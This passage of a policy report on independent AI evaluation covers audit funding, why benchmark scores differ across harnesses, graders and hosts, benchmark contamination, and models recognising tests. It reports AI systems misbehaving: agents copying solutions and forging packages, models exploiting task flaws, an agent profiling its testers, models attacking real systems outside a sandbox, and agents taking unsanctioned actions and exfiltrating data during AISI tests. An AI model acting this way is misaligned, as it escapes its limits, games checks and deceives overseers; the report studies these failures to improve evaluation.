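The reserve would do more for reproducibility than any other part of the plan, because no one has an obvious reason to pay for replication. A company that has passed a test gains little from a second one, and its auditor won't be eager for a rival to check the work. Kalkar and colleagues don't suggest a size for the reserve. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, repeating a single AAL-2 audit in full could cost $1 million or more, so a small reserve would pay mainly for partial reruns. Another part of the fund would support reusable methods and proficiency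 testing, which checks whether evaluators get the right result on a known case.

Kalkar and colleagues take much of their inspiration from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Their fund would go further than the PCAOB.

| Question | Company accounts under the PCAOB | AI evaluations under the pooled fund |
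|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The fund administrator |
| Who pays the auditor? | The company | The fund |
| What does the compulsory fee pay for? | Oversight of auditors | Evaluations, replication, shared methods and the fund's running costs |
| Who pays the fee? | Public companies and broker-dealers | AI companies |
| Who approves the budget? | The Securities and Exchange Commission | A publicly accountable body |

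The PCAOB is a good precedent for a compulsory fee. Congress established it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, and companies that don't pay can face legal action. It isn't a precedent for taking away a company's choice of auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer on that point, because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

Koivula and Tlaie's earlier plan relies on voluntary funding. Companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund that would select and pay assessors. They estimated in 2025 that this would raise about $10–50 million from each top company, enough for several AAL-2 audits. The Frontier Model Forum could start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it.

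A fund that companies paid into voluntarily would be quicker to set up than one that needed a new law, but companies could stop contributing. Meta, for example, put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta for further funding. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year agreements that tie funding to model access, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either one.

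They would also be stricter about what industry money can pay for. They were responding to a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. They would let companies fund shared testing tools but use only neutral money to define what counts as "safe" or "tested". This is a sensible addition to a pooled fund, because a company that can't choose its auditor could still benefit from a standard that is easy to meet.

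None of the five laws and proposals in the earlier table creates a pooled fund. A government that wanted one would have to impose the fees, protect the fund from political pressure and hire people who could judge the bids. Private auditors might do all the testing, but their independence would depend on a public mandate, legal powers and expert staff. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies their plan needs don't exist yet or have no mandate to oversee IVOs.

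The fund also couldn't create experienced evaluators. Many current evaluators share friends, professional contacts and ideas about AI risk with the developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues worry that people in such a close group will overlook the same problems.

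## Whether one test gives comparable results on different developers' models

Several auditors can hold developers to one standard only if a score from one auditor means much the same as a score from another. Published tests come close to this when they consist of questions with short answers, but they often fall well short when the model works as an agent, as it does in most tests of hacking and long software tasks.

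GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, gives fairly comparable results on different developers' models. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the average score of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, varied only from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures. With so few questions, that variation could be due to chance. Epoch AI also compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely.

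A developer's reported score can differ from an independent measurement of the same model. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch suspected that the settings differed but couldn't find the exact cause because details were missing. The Inspect Evals team has also had trouble with missing details.

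### The harness and the effort behind it

For agents, the biggest source of variation is often the harness, or scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software engineering problems in *SWE-bench Pro* with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. On a similar test, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These differences are larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as real progress.

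Some of the reported effects are partly due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial of three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o scored 67% in its best harness and 40% in its worst, a difference of four tasks. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with identical settings changed its score from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

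In the same trial, one harness gave all three models their lowest scores, and another tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. Lowering every model's score equally would leave their ranking unchanged, but a harness that works better with Sonnet than with Haiku changes how the two compare.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how often this happens. They analysed about 30,000 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks. For each benchmark they calculated a reliability between 0 and 1, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. In simplified notation, the formula for ranking models is:

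reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance between models, T is the variance due to some tasks suiting some models better, H is the corresponding variance for harnesses, and R is the remaining noise. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses.

Hardy and colleagues found reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 when they ranked complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 when they ranked the models themselves. Adding tasks shrinks two of the error terms but doesn't change H/h, so even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two harnesses, but the formula shows why a longer test often can't make model rankings reliable.

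Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends using the strongest realistic harness and budget to find out what a model can do at its best. To compare models, it recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance.

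A shared harness can understate the abilities of a model that needs a feature the harness lacks. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long attack and kept the useful details. But if evaluators build a special harness for each model, the scores partly measure the evaluators' skill at building harnesses.

OpenAI suggests its own open-source tool, Codex CLI, as one possible shared harness for coding agents. Anyone can inspect and run it, but a rival could still object that it may suit OpenAI's models best, just as Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's tool than in a standard one.

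### Limits, refusals and access

The same token limit can hold back one model and make no difference to another. OpenAI cites an AISI cyber range on which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise on two weaker models, in which doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. One of those models had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark, but it was mostly repeating itself, so extra tokens didn't help. Time limits can also affect models unevenly, because a slow model may run out of time on a task that it could have finished.

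Changing the number of attempts per question can change a model's expected score, depending on how the attempts are combined. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* notes that Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 attempts on GPQA, which affects the score's precision but not its expected value. OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers when it tested o1 on a mathematics competition, but the most common of only 8 for o3. The most common of 64 answers can be right more often than the most common of 8, so this change can affect the expected score.

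As with ExploitBench, a low score on a public product may only mean that the model refused to help. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators report whether refusals affected a test and, if so, on how many tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both the underlying model and the complete system with its safeguards. The two results measure different things, so an evaluator shouldn't compare one company's underlying model with another company's complete system.

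Differences in access can also change the conclusion when the scores are the same. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo could read the model's raw reasoning, and 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in a control version. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed those signs. If one developer shares its model's reasoning and another doesn't, evaluators running the same test are more likely to find such signs in the first developer's model.

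### Graders and model versions

Decisions about how to treat cheating substantially changed METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, and they can also change how models rank. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but lowered it to about 6 after discounting successes that exploited flaws in the tasks or scoring. Without that adjustment, GPT-5.4 could have ranked above a model that reached 10 hours without such exploits.

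Two evaluators may also be testing different versions of a model without realising it. Many companies host the same open-weight models, some better than others. The Decoder reported that in Epoch AI's tests, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Epoch traced such gaps to overloaded servers, replies that stopped early and length limits lower than advertised. In one case, Amazon's hosting service didn't receive the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

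Epoch made these gaps look larger than they would be in a careful evaluation, because it counted an answer as wrong if the host still returned an error after three retries, which it doesn't normally do when it publishes scores. Still, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a generic one that many evaluators use. Evaluators can download the weights and host the model themselves, but then they have to make sure their own set-up is right.

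### Three joint tests by government institutes

An international network of government AI safety institutes has run three joint exercises to find out how much these choices matter. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) points out that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the main tests |
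|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and academic questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Responses to harmful requests in 10 languages | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed agents, one closed and one open-weight | Whether agents behaved safely in 9 languages | Singapore |
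| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open-weight models | Hacking exercises under different settings | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

The 2024 exercise gives the clearest comparison between institutes. The Singapore, UK and US institutes all ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on the same model, after showing it eight worked examples. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes then shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had used different token limits and different methods of extracting the final answer from the model's reply. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

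On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and the UK gave only basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5 and 73.3 respectively. This time the scores differed because the institutes put in different amounts of effort, not because anyone had made a mistake.

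The February 2025 exercise was mainly about graders. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. A language model graded the replies, and then people who knew each language graded them again. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that the automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Disagreement exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, a reply opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the automated grader accepted it because of the warning.

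Human grading was imperfect too. Most languages had few graders, and they sometimes changed their minds when they saw a reply again. Grading also depended on national law. One prompt involved the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's institute graded the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016. The same prompt therefore tested respect for copyright only where the poem was still protected.

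Japan and Australia also reran the prompts in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different hosting set-ups. These reruns could have shown how well the test carried over between laboratories, but the exercise's main findings include no figure for the difference.

Agents proved harder to grade. In the fraud and data-leak tests of July 2025, two automated graders disagreed with people on 15–36% and 23–41% of tasks, depending on the language. Some disagreements were about the task itself. For example, the automated graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were usually more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin, so evaluators can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount.

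A safe-looking score could also reflect incompetence. Both agents seemed better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in files when they worked in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspected the agents were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, because their tools failed more often and they left more harmful tasks half-finished. If that's right, their safety scores in Farsi could get worse as the models improve.

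In the cybersecurity tests, the institutes changed one setting at a time. Each of the two models had ten attempts at every task in two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and Intercode. Changing the prompt or removing one of the tools had no significant overall effect. Raising the temperature clearly lowered one model's scores but not the other's. Seah and colleagues are inconsistent about which model declined. Their analysis shows a decline for Model E, but their closing list of findings names Model F.

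Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A stronger model might have worked around the mistake, so a single fault can lower the score of one developer's model more than another's.

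The cybersecurity tests are encouraging because many settings made little difference, but they involved only two models, both well below today's best. They also don't show how much results would differ if each institute ran the whole test independently, because the institutes agreed on a common baseline and divided up the variations. The best evidence on that still comes from 2024, when three institutes tested one model.

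### What an attack success rate measures

Tests of safeguards add another problem, because the result depends on the attacker as well as the model. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences in these rates often come from measurement choices, and that two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the prompts and graders measure those quantities accurately.

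A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an older Meta model, found that the first succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and the second on 31%. But for the first attack, the researchers sampled 392 responses to each prompt (8 from each of 49 settings) and used another model to pick the most promising. For the second, they took only one final response. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The 58-point gap could therefore come largely from the number of tries.

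Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study to a smaller version of Llama 2 without any special attack. They tried each prompt 50 times, using a high temperature to vary the responses, and succeeded at least once on 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had reached 88%. The graders weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a sophisticated attack may have added little to what repetition could achieve.

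Many of the prompts weren't very harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were fine. A model that answered all ten would still have looked very unsafe.

A grader can also create a difference between two equally safe models. The expected attack success rate is:

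measured rate = (a × true rate) + (b × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. The difference arises because the grader makes different errors on each model. On the first, it recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%. In a similar real case, two graders often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

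Chouldechova and colleagues use well-known papers and older models to show that these problems can be large, but they don't estimate how often the problems reverse a ranking. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also criticizes their diagnosis for not showing which gaps in the evidence more data could close. More data helps when successful attacks are rare. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. But if the grader treats two models differently, running 10,000 attempts makes the comparison more precise without removing the grader's bias.

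### How large a gap between two models has to be

Comparisons between models are less precise when separate evaluators test them. Suppose, for example, that two models each score about 50% on 200 tasks. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. Suppose also that differences in harnesses, limits and graders make evaluators' scores vary by a standard deviation of 5 points. This figure is an assumption, but it is close to the standard deviation of 4.7 points among the three institutes' scores on SQuAD2.0.

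The smallest gap that is significant at the 95% level is:

gap = 1.96 × √(2 × (p(1 − p)/n + s²))

In this formula p is the score, n is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation between evaluators. The 2 is there because both scores contain error. If separate evaluators test the two models, and p is 0.5, n is 200 and s is 0.05, the formula gives 1.96 × √(2 × (0.00125 + 0.0025)), or about 17 points. If one evaluator tests both models and its bias is the same for each, the bias cancels when you subtract one score from the other, so s is zero and a gap of about 10 points is enough.

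| Number of tasks | Gap needed with separate evaluators | Gap needed with one evaluator and equal bias |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 17 points | About 10 points |
| 800 | About 15 points | About 5 points |
| Unlimited | About 14 points | None |

Using four times as many tasks would halve the smallest gap between two models' scores that a single evaluator could detect, but it would barely reduce that gap when a different evaluator tests each model. The calculation assumes that the two models' chance errors are independent. In practice, models often fail on the same hard tasks, so evaluators could detect somewhat smaller gaps by comparing the models task by task.

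The assumption of equal bias fails whenever the evaluator's choices affect the models differently. The harness may suit one model better, or a token limit may stop only the stronger one. One model may refuse where the other doesn't, or the grader may misread one model's style. The assumption also fails if the evaluator gets a version without safeguards from one developer and only the public product from another, or changes its methods between the two tests.

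Using one evaluator for both models probably removes only part of the evaluator's effect in most cases. If the models share only half the variance from the 5-point evaluator effect, one evaluator would need a gap of about 14 points to tell them apart with 200 tasks, and 11 with 800. That's still better than using separate evaluators, but most of the benefit of the longer test is lost.

### What publication can fix

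Fuller publication could remove much of the variation that comes from undisclosed settings and simple mistakes. When the three institutes compared code and transcripts for GSM8K, the standard deviation of their scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. If publication could cut the assumed standard deviation from 5 points to 1, separate evaluators would need a gap of only about 10 points with 200 tasks, and about 6 with 800. They would do almost as well as a single evaluator whose bias is the same for both models.

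GSM8K is an unusually favourable case, though, because it is easy to grade, the model got nearly everything right, and the institutes' experts met every week. For agents, evaluators would need to publish full logs like those that Inspect keeps, and name the host. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't work out how other researchers had calculated an attack success rate, even from the published code. With detailed logs, a second team could at least recalculate the rate for both systems using one attempt per prompt, instead of comparing one attempt with 392.

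Publication helps less when the difference comes from skill or access. A second team can copy a better prompt or harness from a report, but won't learn from it how to get the best from the next model. A report also can't give outsiders AISI's secret attack methods or the safeguard-free model versions it receives. For tests that depend on these, a comparison is fair only if the same team examines both models with similar access and effort.

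That team doesn't have to belong to a government. METR already uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for different developers' models. When it added tasks and moved its tests to Inspect, it re-evaluated models under the new set-up instead of mixing old scores with new ones. But the comparison could still be incomplete if one developer refused deeper access.

A common evaluator should also avoid relying on a single harness or benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. A balanced selection of tasks would be about as reliable as the full set and would cost about $19,000 instead of more than $47,000. Many organisations could afford that, but it covers only automated tests of general ability. Testing safeguards or dangerous skills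 by hand, where a common evaluator is most useful, would cost far more.

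## How long a published test stays valid and what staff it needs

Hardy and colleagues' balanced selection of tasks costs about $19,000 to run, but evaluators can keep reusing it only while the tasks still measure what models can do. Published tests stop working for four main reasons:

- The best models solve almost everything, so scores no longer show which model is stronger or how fast abilities are growing.
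- Tasks and their solutions get into models' training data, or an agent finds them online during the test.
- The grading proves faulty, often on tasks that earlier models were too weak to reach.
- Models recognise that they are in a test and may behave differently because of it.

The first can happen quickly. GPT-6 Astra has already solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which took five months to build. The first three all appear in the history of SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. OpenAI tracks coding progress under the framework it uses to manage severe risks, though SWE-bench Verified doesn't directly test dangerous abilities. People have also documented the test's decline in unusual detail.

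### SWE-bench Verified from launch to withdrawal

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each task pairs a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the code change that resolved it. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the change, and has to write its own solution. Hidden tests check that the solution works and that nothing else has broken.

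OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many of these tasks were unfair. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, some reports were too vague, and some tests could fail because of how the computer was set up. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. It published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon reported scores on it with most major releases.

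Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause, so it had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), even though three engineers had approved every task in 2024.

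The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail the report never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In other tasks, the tests check for work beyond what the report describes. One report describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests cover three.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best model could legitimately gain only about three more points.

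Some models also seemed to be solving faulty tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

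OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the benchmark scores and asked other developers to do the same.

It is harder to say how much the leaks inflated scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) rescored the top ten entries after removing tasks it flagged as contaminated. Success rates fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a related test covering more programming languages. On SWE-bench Verified, the drop was largest for the harder tasks.

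Other signs of memorisation are open to dispute. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models could name the right file to change up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark. But *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that engineers chose the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which could also make the file easier to guess. Its audit found that many tasks were open to contamination but confirmed fewer cases.

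Developers can correct for some of this. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens several versions of SWE-bench for tasks that a model seems to have memorised and leaves those tasks out of its headline scores. This makes each score a better measure of the model's ability, but developers who exclude different tasks are no longer reporting results on the same test. The faulty grading alone would have been a good reason to retire SWE-bench Verified for the strongest models.

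### Repairing the successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks from Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

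OpenAI's engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the main problem they chose most often was weak tests, which can let a bad solution pass. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, mostly had faults that can make a good solution fail. A model that failed all of these other tasks would score at most about 75%, but the best score was already 80.3%. The extra points must have come from lucky guesses, remembered or copied solutions, or mistakes in the audit.

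In October 2026 Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI released a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how they did it:

1. One AI agent compared each task's instructions with its hidden tests and reference solution, and a human auditor reviewed what it flagged.
2. Four combinations of models and harnesses attempted every task. A language model then judged whether each failure was the model's fault or the task's.
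3. The two checks flagged 200 tasks, and 23 contracted engineers decided whether each complaint was right.
4. When engineers rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve it from the new text.
5. A final review of the whole set led to changes in another 340 tasks, mostly in the files that control grading.

The second check found 39 faulty tasks that the first had missed. In one, the instructions led models to report an app as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Nobody would notice the mismatch until a model could reach that step and follow the instructions exactly.

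The team had to make separate repairs to address cheating. While agents still had internet access, one leading model copied the published solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Without internet access, some agents forged software packages that they couldn't download. The team now takes only the agent's code changes and grades them on a clean copy of the system, where forgeries outside those changes have no effect.

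In total, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and threw out 89, which is 66% of the original set. The contractors spent 404 hours on this, about ten working weeks for one person. That doesn't count the time of the project's own team, but it is still a modest amount of work for a widely used test.

| Test | Released | Tasks | Human checking | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates | OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 |
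| SWE-Bench Pro | 2025 | 731 public | People wrote the task specifications | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642 | 23 contracted engineers worked 404 hours | The best model scored 99.4% at launch |

The repaired test was already nearly too easy for the strongest models when it was released. Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks. Dan and colleagues argue that the test can still separate weaker models, compare costs and catch faults in new products. They also offer a harder set of 51 tasks. Scores on it range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even this set doesn't separate the top four systems. Safety evaluators care most about the strongest models, so they would need new tasks as well as repaired ones.

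Repairing SWE-Bench Pro also made its scores harder to compare over time. Dan and colleagues describe another team that fixed 102 tasks and released its own SWE-Bench Pro Verified. A score reported on "SWE-Bench Pro" could now come from any of three tests, which have different tasks or different protections against cheating. Version numbers help readers tell the tests apart, but someone still has to rerun older models before their scores can be compared with newer ones.

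Private organisations found the faults in SWE-bench, published them and paid for the repairs without a public mandate or legal powers, which lends some support to open protocols. But SWE-bench has many users with a commercial reason to fix it, while a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon has far fewer. Most engineers who could spot a mistake in that kind of test will never be allowed to see it.

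### Models that know they are being tested

The fourth problem is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test, then behave worse with real users. This can happen even when the test's tasks and grading are sound. GPT-5.5, for example, often showed signs of suspecting that Apollo Research was testing its alignment.

Agents can also work out who is testing them. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed environment on its research platform. AISI reported that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite the staff's countermeasures. This is one case, and it doesn't show that the agent would have used the knowledge to change its behaviour. But an evaluator that reuses one environment for years gives models more chances to learn to recognise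 it.

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation, which can be more dangerous. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which a model had reached the open internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how three Claude models responded. The prompt had told them that they had no internet access, but the environment, supplied by the private firm Irregular, was misconfigured. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the live internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

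Both mistakes make a result hard to interpret. If a model attacks because it thinks nothing is real, the test is weak evidence of how it would treat a target it knew to be real. Evaluators therefore have to read the model's reasoning as well as its score, and keep changing environments that models have learned to recognise, both of which are hard for someone who only downloads the test.

### What it took to make AISI's tests safe again

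AISI's own incident happened while AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. Between July 25 and July 28, 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI gives several reasons. In some runs, staff had set up the prompt wrongly, so the agent acted as if it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. Staff also hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people. AISI had given the agents open internet access, a risk it had accepted with weaker models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

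This last reason casts doubt on the idea that a published protocol is enough. A team that had faithfully copied AISI's procedure from a year earlier would have copied the open internet connection too, even though the procedure had since become more dangerous without anyone changing it.

AISI's security staff noticed the problem on July 28, when monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's records within minutes, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the response began as much as three days after the first unsanctioned action, because nobody was watching the test live.

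Over the following days, staff searched all 122 runs with automated tools and read transcripts by hand. They worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn the people the agents had contacted. AISI also planned an outside review by METR and began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Meanwhile, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) explains that several teams worked on the repair with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on cyber defence. They tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how they design tests. After about two months, AISI could resume most of its work, though it described this as only the first phase.

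After the incidents, the NCSC had made a similar point about live monitoring, warning that detection after the fact would not be enough. On October 23, almost three months after the alert, AISI was still publishing research into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

A small team could probably have shut down the runs. It would have struggled to investigate the incident and rebuild the test environment while keeping other evaluations going, such as the simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra that AISI published in late September. The incident supports having permanent security and evaluation staff, whether in a public or a private organisation. Irregular, which is private, also added safeguards after models from both Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet from its test environment.

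### What nine other industries suggest

How many permanent staff would a public body need? The most direct attempt at an answer is from 2024. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine systems of outside auditing, mostly in the US:

- safety certification of civil aircraft;
- approval of medical software;
- approval of radio devices;
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants;
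- cybersecurity in the electricity grid;
- cybersecurity at government contractors;
- audits of public companies' accounts;
- monitoring of risk in financial securities;
- audits of large online platforms in the EU.

The researchers scored each field on how severe and uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to check a company's claims, how sensitive the information was and how few companies dominated the market. They then compared these scores with how much of the auditing public bodies did themselves. Public bodies did more where the scores were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where the possible harm was lower and there were many more products or firms to check.

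Stein and colleagues think advanced AI has more in common with the first group if its risks are as serious as many experts fear. They recommend that public bodies participate directly in tests that involve critical risks, secret information or access to a model's internals. Private auditors, under public supervision, could handle company governance, most security audits and simple benchmarks.

Their estimate of what the public body would need has three parts:

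- **Staff:** hundreds of people in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU, with up to a dozen on a single threat.
- **Skills:** a mixed team of computer engineers, compliance specialists and experts in fields such as cybersecurity. At the US Food and Drug Administration, more than 70% of the members of auditing teams are technical specialists.
- **Access:** the developer's models, security systems and premises, with security clearances for the most sensitive work.

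By this standard, the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit are far too few, but the estimate is weak evidence for any particular number. Stein and colleagues scaled the staffing of existing regulators to the size of the US generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. They call the result a rough first approximation and admit that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. For example, revenue could double while the number of leading developers stayed the same.

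Stein and colleagues also didn't measure whether the audits were effective, so their comparison shows only what governments do. Nine cases are too few to separate one cause from another, and some of their measures are crude. For example, they judged how uncertain an industry's risks were partly by the length of its technical standards.

Their argument about skills and access holds up better, because it doesn't depend on the scaling. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, add that an evaluator may need to know how a test was built to interpret its results. If the builders leave, their successors may be able to run the test but not to tell what a strange score means. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy. Outside specialists without clearances can write many biological tests, such as tests of how well a model helps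 with laboratory problems.

A public body can start much smaller than Stein and colleagues suggest. According to UK AISI, the British department that set it up had one AI researcher in June 2023, and about a year later AISI had a technical team of more than 30. In November of that year, UK AISI reported that building its first sets of tests had taken thousands of hours. That is several times the hours the contractors spent repairing SWE-Bench Pro, though AISI had to create its tests from scratch.

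### AISI and CAISI compared

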